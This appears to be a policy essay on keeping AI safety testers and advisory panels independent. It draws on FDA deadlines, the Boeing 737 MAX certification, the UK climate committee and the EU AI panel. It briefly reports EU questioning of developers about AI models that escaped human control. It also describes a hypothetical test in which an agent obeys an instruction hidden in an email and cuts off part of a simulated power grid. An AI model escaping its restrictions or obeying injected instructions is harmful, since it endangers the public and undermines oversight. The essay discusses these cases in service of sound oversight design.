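If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Because withdrawals are rare, the true figure could be from under 3 to about 36 percent. FDA officials disputed the data the same year. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, found the pattern again and suggests that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. Harder drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would explain part of the result.

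Slow reviews harm people too. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn took at most 56,000. On those figures, the law benefited patients overall, even if the deadlines made some individual decisions worse.

AI testers already work to a deadline set by the company's release date. The American executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. If testers need 40, they have to either publish an unfinished report or publish nothing, and "we found no serious problem" can easily mean that they ran out of time. Testers could warn readers of this by publishing how many days they had and which tests they didn't finish, which would take very little effort.

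### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A regulator that can't afford enough experts can also use the company's own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes Boeing employees to approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

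The committee found several occasions when Boeing employees with FAA duties knew something important and did not tell the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed telling people outside the company that MCAS was part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

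These employees could be influenced without bribes because they had careers at Boeing and their colleagues were behind schedule. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Missing information was only part of the problem. FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A December 2020 law gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and barred the company from interfering with them.

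AI safety bodies don't certify anything, but they do rely on companies for facts they can't check, such as whether the model they tested is the one the company later released. They will probably be more tempted to delegate work to companies as developers release models faster. An institute with 100 testers could save months of work by asking a company to run the routine tests and report the results. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that the institute should at least choose the tests itself, repeat some of them without warning, and give the company's engineers a way to report problems without going through their managers.

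### What testers lose without cooperation

Supporters of close cooperation can answer that both the FAA and the AI institutes need the companies' knowledge, and that refusing it would also be dangerous. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. He was defending his agency's methods, but the FAA would have struggled to find even a much smaller number of engineers who understood modern airliners.

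An AI institute that didn't work with companies could still test some models without permission. The US center could evaluate DeepSeek's models because the Chinese company lets anyone download them. But most of the strongest American models run only on computers that their developers or business partners control, so an outside tester would have to wait for the release and then use the model like any other customer. If the tester failed to get dangerous instructions from the model, the safeguards might be strong, or the company might have noticed and blocked the account. The tester also couldn't measure what the model would do without its safeguards, which is what a government most needs to know if someone might steal the model.

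Distance from the companies would also weaken the testers' warnings. At the October hearing, Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if the institute or the intelligence services showed it convincing evidence of danger, and OpenAI's representative said his company could halt a release or training (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). Both added that they can't always switch off a model that another firm is running. Since Britain has no power to order a withdrawal, the company would decide whether the evidence was convincing. Its engineers could easily dismiss a report by outsiders who had never seen how the model worked.

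## How outside experts and advisory commissions are chosen, heard and dismissed

Outside experts can strengthen a finding that ministers or companies would otherwise ignore. Professors, doctors and former officials who advise a government part-time usually have another salary, so they risk less than government staff by giving unwelcome advice. But a minister can choose experts who agree with her, dismiss them, keep their advice secret or leave it unanswered. An advisory body's influence therefore depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, whether its advice is public and whether the government must respond to it.

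The table compares five bodies from other fields with two that advise on AI.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Must the government answer? | Is the advice public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate Change Committee (UK) | Ministers of the UK's four governments | The same ministers, on limited grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US, closed in 1995) | A board of 12 members of Congress chose the director | The same board | No | Yes, apart from secret material |
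| Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (UK) | Health ministers | Health ministers | In England, ministers must act on certain recommendations | Yes |
| Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (US) | Health secretary | Health secretary | No | Yes |
| Drug advisory committees (US) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA | The FDA must record its reasons | Mostly |
| Scientific panel on AI (EU) | European Commission | European Commission, for breaking the panel's rules | Only in part, and not in public | Opinions are, with exceptions |
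| Advisory board of the UK institute | The government | No rule in law | No | No rule in law |

### Climate advice that ministers have to answer

Britain created its Climate Change Committee in 2008, because cutting emissions takes longer than any government lasts. The committee recommends five-year limits on the country's emissions, called "carbon budgets", about 12 years before each one starts. Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg explain that governments choose its members for individual merit, not to represent an interest group or party.

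Ministers set carbon budgets with Parliament's approval, but *Consultation on carbon budgets*, a section of the law that established the committee, requires them to take its advice into account first. If a minister departs from the committee's recommendation, the *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) also requires the minister to publish the reasons. The committee must give reasons too, as the *Climate Change Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) state for its advice on the long-term target, so anyone can compare the two arguments.

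Every summer the Committee on Climate Change reports to Parliament on the country's progress, and the government has until mid-October to reply in writing. HM Government's *Government response to the Committee on Climate Change* (2015) is one of these replies.

Governments have so far followed the Climate Change Committee's advice on the level of every carbon budget. In June 2026 ministers agreed to legislate for the seventh, which covers 2038 to 2042, at the recommended 535 million tonnes. But the Environmental Audit Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) shows that ministers rejected or put off several of that parliamentary committee's requests for detailed plans. A limit that starts in 12 years is politically much easier for a minister to accept than a plan to change people's heating next winter, so the record on budgets probably overstates the Climate Change Committee's influence.

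A 2013 dispute over the carbon budget for 2023 to 2027 is better evidence. Ministers planned to review the budget, and MPs wanted them to drop the review. On December 11 the advisory committee said the budget "should not and cannot be changed". According to UK Parliament's *No justification for review of carbon budgets*, the government had replied to the MPs a day earlier, so its reply didn't consider this advice, and the energy minister then told the MPs he hadn't read the advice yet. Ministers could delay answering the committee but couldn't avoid it, and in July 2014 they left the budget unchanged.

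*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined every mention of the committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018 to find out how politicians used its advice. All the major parties used its analysis, and used it more over time. Members cited it to hold the government to account and to argue for stronger policies, including on subjects beyond its work on carbon budgets, such as flood defenses and energy. The study found little evidence that ministers used the committee merely to justify what they had already decided.

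Mentions in Parliament measure attention, though, and a minister can lose an argument there without changing a policy. Fankhauser had also been a member of the committee for most of those years. And the period was easy, because almost every MP had voted for the law. That agreement has since broken down, and in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law.

Ministers can also weaken such a body without changing its charter, and a duty to answer its advice does not make them fill its empty seats. In 2018 the same three researchers warned that lost funding and slow appointments could undermine the committee, Research Professional News (2018) reported. From the summer of 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for about two years.

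### A neutral office that Congress closed

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, advised Congress on subjects from nuclear waste to medical equipment. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, governed the office, chose its director for a six-year term and approved its studies. This gave the office more protection against control by one party than most advisory bodies have had.

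In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains how the Office of Technology Assessment became neutral. Early on, some Republicans suspected it of serving Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who had helped to found it. Its leaders learned that they had to avoid such a reputation. Unlike an adviser to the president, who has one boss and feels pressure to share his aims, an adviser to Congress has many bosses who disagree, and helping one side makes enemies on the other. So the office put people with opposing interests on the panel for each study and described policy options without recommending one.

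This worked for about two decades. Then Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The office cost about $22 million a year. Some members still resented its skeptical work on President Reagan's missile defense plans, but Bimber doesn't think bias was the main reason for the closure. The office had mostly served committee chairs, and few other members had relied on it. Its neutrality had protected it from enemies but had not won it committed defenders. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not agree, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it.

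The Congressional Budget Office was just as careful to be neutral, and it survived. Congress needs its estimates of what bills will cost, so closing it would have interrupted the work of every committee. The difference suggests that an AI advisory body should have a regular role in some decision that politicians have to make. A duty for ministers to respond to its recommendations could give it one.

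### Vaccines: a duty to act and a power to dismiss

In England, regulations from 2009 require the health secretary to carry out certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies only if the health secretary asked for the advice, the advice concerns a national vaccination program, and the committee has shown that the vaccine is worth its cost.

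In March 2014 the committee recommended vaccinating babies against meningitis B, provided that the government could buy the vaccine at a low enough price. This condition kept the manufacturer from charging whatever it wanted. Negotiations took a year, and vaccination began in September 2015.

The committee may also decline to recommend something a minister wants. In September 2021 it judged that the health benefit of COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15 was too small to justify vaccinating all of them. It suggested that ministers ask the country's chief medical officers about wider effects, such as missed school. The medical officers favored vaccination, and ministers went ahead. Consulting them was reasonable because the committee had suggested it, but a minister could also turn to other advisers just to get the answer they want.

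The American vaccine committee is weaker in law, but insurers and a federal program for poorer children use its advice to decide which vaccines to pay for. On June 9, 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said that a clean sweep would restore public trust. He also said that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. Members served staggered terms partly so that no single administration could choose them all, but no rule required Kennedy to show that any of them had done wrong.

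Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, several of them known for criticizing vaccines or pandemic policy. In August the White House fired Susan Monarez, the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which adopts or rejects the committee's advice. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve whatever the committee recommended. Kennedy denied this. In December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and the agency adopted the change.

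By then many people had stopped relying on the committee. Four western states had formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice, and the American Academy of Pediatrics had published its own schedule. So a minister who replaces all the experts can get the advice he wants but may lose much of the audience that made it valuable. That risk gives an advisory body some protection, although parents who receive contradictory advice are worse off.

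The two countries' experiences also show that forcing ministers to follow advice carries a risk. If a committee's recommendations bind a minister, she has more reason to care who sits on it, and the English committee's members have little legal protection if she wants to replace them. A minister who only has to give reasons for rejecting advice is less tempted to control appointments, because she can reject a recommendation without replacing the people who made it.

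### Advisers with ties to one company or several

Kennedy's complaint about conflicts of interest was out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the share of the vaccine committee's members with a declared conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. But Kanter's earlier paper, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found that such conflicts can matter.

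The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Pham-Kanter compared the votes of 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011 with their financial ties. The last column below shows what her estimates would mean if half of the members without ties voted for the company.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with no ties | Would vote for the company |
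| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to the company seeking approval | 1.49 times | 60% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 times | 54% |
| A seat on that company's advisory board, and none on a competitor's | 4.97 times | 83% |

Chance could easily explain the small difference for members with ties to several companies. These members may have been more even-handed because a drug that helps one client can take sales from another. Companies may also hire advisers who already like their products, so the study can't show that money changed anyone's vote. Either way, someone choosing a committee should worry most about experts who work for a single firm.

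In AI, this finding would apply best when a panel judges one developer's model. It would be less reassuring if the panel were advising on a rule that would delay every developer's models. An expert who consults for three developers would then have three clients with the same interest, so those ties would add up and no longer balance each other.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA disagreed with 22 percent of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that in three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than the experts. The agency evidently wanted more from the committees than approval for its own plans. But the 78 percent agreement doesn't measure the committees' influence, because the agency's staff had studied the same evidence and would often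 have reached the same decision alone.

Under a 1997 law, the FDA has 90 days after a committee's recommendation to tell the company its decision or explain the delay, and it must document its reasons. In November 2020, no member of an FDA committee voted that a key trial showed the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was effective. The agency approved it the following June, arguing that the drug removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. This didn't satisfy everyone on the committee, and three members resigned. Because the vote and the explanation were public, doctors and insurers could judge for themselves, and few doctors prescribed the drug and few insurers paid for it.

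### The EU's panel of AI experts

The European Union has the most detailed rules for outside AI advisers. Its 60-member scientific panel helps the AI Office enforce the law on general-purpose models. The Commission invited applications in the summer of 2025 and announced the members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

National governments influenced who joined the EU's scientific panel on AI but did not choose its members. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three members if it has qualified applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from Europe. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, called the quotas unrealistic because a country as small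 as Malta might not have an expert on the most advanced AI. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wanted specialists who had tested leading models themselves. Even with these quotas, the panel includes several people from organizations that test models, as well as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. Earlier jobs don't disqualify them, so the panel can include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest.

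ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) had asked for a stricter approach. The Irish civil liberties group argued that AI companies had spent years building influence in universities, and that officials have to eliminate conflicts of interest, not just manage them. It also warned that companies could get enforcement decisions overturned in court if the panel wasn't impartial, as a drug company had recently done. Zenner, by contrast, thought research grants or testing contracts were acceptable for some members if enough others had no such ties and the group was impartial as a whole. Pham-Kanter's results partly support him, but the legal risk favors the stricter view, because a developer that lost a case would look for even one member with a tie to a competitor.

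The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes. It can also lead the Commission to place the model in a category with stricter safety duties.

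An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which is 31 when every seat is full. If 25 members wanted to send one, 15 opposed it and 20 felt they didn't know enough to vote, the alert would fail, although most of those with an opinion supported it. The panel could avoid this by counting silence as agreement, which its rules may allow. Asking the Commission to demand information from a company takes the support of only a third of the members.

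The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, but that period starts only once it considers the alert complete, and it can ask for more information first. The regulation requires the Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but not when it decides not to act on an alert and closes it. An alert is the more serious step, so the Office should explain a refusal to act on one more fully.

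The pay rules could also discourage independent work. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests. A busy professor would have to investigate a model for free and then persuade 30 colleagues. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a post mentioned in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. He should make it easier for the panel to get a hearing, but he now has ties to both the panel that sends alerts and the Office that receives them.

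The panel has a short record. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting about AI models that had escaped human control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members then contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which required the companies to describe every case in which a model broke out of its restrictions. The companies also had to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

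Within six months of being appointed, the advisers had contributed to questions that companies were legally bound to answer. That is a respectable start, and British advisers have no equivalent power. But the Commission's account mentions no alert, and the AI Office was already investigating these companies' products. An alert about a model that the office had decided not to investigate would be a harder test.

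### British advisers with several jobs

The advisory board of Britain's 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce had much simpler rules. Besides the three national security officials, its first members were Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard and the investor Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair. The taskforce promised that appointments would follow its ministry's ordinary policy on conflicts of interest. It announced no fixed terms, no duty on ministers to reply and no plan to publish the board's advice. The serving officials would also have found it hard to criticize a minister in public.

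The AI Security Institute still listed an advisory board in 2026. The board's discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever changed the institute's position.

The government did pay attention to investments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that Hogarth, who chaired the institute while remaining a partner in an investment firm, sold his Anthropic shares at their value on the day he became chair. He gained nothing from later events. This is a better rule than ordinary divestment, which lets an adviser choose a good moment to sell.

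In early 2025 Clifford was the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, chair of the research agency ARIA, a member of the institute's board and head of an investment company. The adviser's job was unpaid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out 15 conditions for it, including a ban on new investments in AI companies. The ministry did not expect his work for ARIA or the institute to conflict with the adviser's job. The conditions dealt thoroughly with his holdings, but the trouble in 2026 came from a new employer.

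Officials learned of Clifford's move to Anthropic on July 31, 2026, a month before the public did, and in August they agreed on safeguards for him to hold that job while chairing ARIA. But two days after the news broke, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest", and two days later he decided to resign from ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that ARIA was already an Anthropic customer and that nobody had accused him of impropriety.

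The science minister answered the committee on September 18, the date it had asked for. McDonald (2026) explained that Clifford would stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every two weeks. The minister also ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts.

His letter was prompt and detailed, but it didn't address whether some conflicts are too large for recusal. The Business and Trade Committee had asked the department to publish its assessment of the conflict, and the letter described only the result. Neither committee's letter nor the reply mentioned the institute's advisory board, although ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed Clifford as the board's vice-chair that January. He may have left the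 board before he joined Anthropic. If he hadn't, he was advising the people who test his employer's models, which would seem a more serious conflict than the one MPs asked about.

### From a finding to a minister's reply

The exchange over Clifford shows that a minister can reply on time and still avoid the hardest question. A "respond or explain" duty for an AI safety body would therefore need to specify what a reply must contain. American transport law offers a model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must state in writing within 90 days whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal.

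AI changes faster than transport, so 30 days might be a better limit. The duty to reply should cover only formal recommendations, because a minister who had to answer every test result would soon sign standard letters without reading them. The reply should say whether the minister disputes the evidence, accepts it but weighs the risks differently, or lacks the power to act. The first calls for a new test, the second for a political debate and the third for a new law.

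In an imaginary case, British electricity companies want an AI agent to manage repairs. The institute builds a copy of a control room and hides an instruction in an email from a supplier. In 12 of 200 attempts, the agent obeys and cuts off part of the simulated network. The developer improves the agent, and the failures fall to two in 200. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. The institute recommends that the agent only draft repair plans, for an engineer to approve, until it completes 600 attempts without a failure.

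| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The institute sends its recommendation to the minister and the full report to a committee of MPs |
| 7 | It publishes the result and the recommendation but not the wording of the hidden instruction |
| 30 | The minister publishes her reply |
| 45 | The committee questions the minister and the institute |
| 180 | The minister reports on what she has done |

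The minister accepts the test result and most of the recommendation, but she wants to let one region use the agent fully. She says faster repairs there would cut outages by 3,000 household-hours a month. A successful attack would cut off 5,000 households for four hours, or 20,000 household-hours. She assumes one planted email a month and a failure rate of 1 percent, so the expected harm is 200 household-hours a month, far less than the benefit.

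The institute can now show exactly where it disagrees. The harm would equal the benefit if attackers sent 15 such emails a month at a failure rate of 1 percent, or about four a month at 3.6 percent. The test can't show how many emails attackers will send, so the committee asks the National Cyber Security Centre, which thinks ten a month is possible. The minister keeps her trial but promises to stop it if the region receives more than three planted emails in any month. The trial is safer than the one she first proposed, although the institute has not won the argument. Without the duty to reply, nobody outside her office would have known that her decision depended on a guess about the number of emails.

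A minister might miss the deadline for replying. A court could order her to reply, but it could not tell her what to decide. The institute could also publish a list of overdue replies at no cost. If her reasons were secret, she could give them to the committee of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence services.

Companies could also keep experts' findings from MPs. In November 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with parts blacked out at the company's request. When Byrne's committee asked about the missing parts, White (2026) refused in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, to provide them, saying they could help other developers. White admitted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A minister's duty to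 respond would not have given MPs the missing parts, so the law would also have to let the institute publish its own test results without a developer's consent.

The duty also gives ministers a reason to prevent formal recommendations. An official might informally suggest that the electricity finding would be better as a private note, and a director who needs the minister's help with other matters might agree. Outside experts could make this harder if the law gave the institute's advisory board access to completed tests and let a third of its members send the minister a recommendation, with the same 30 days for a reply. The EU already uses the one-third threshold for its panel's information requests. Since the minister would probably appoint the board, its members would need staggered fixed terms and protection from the kind of mass dismissal that American vaccine advisers experienced.
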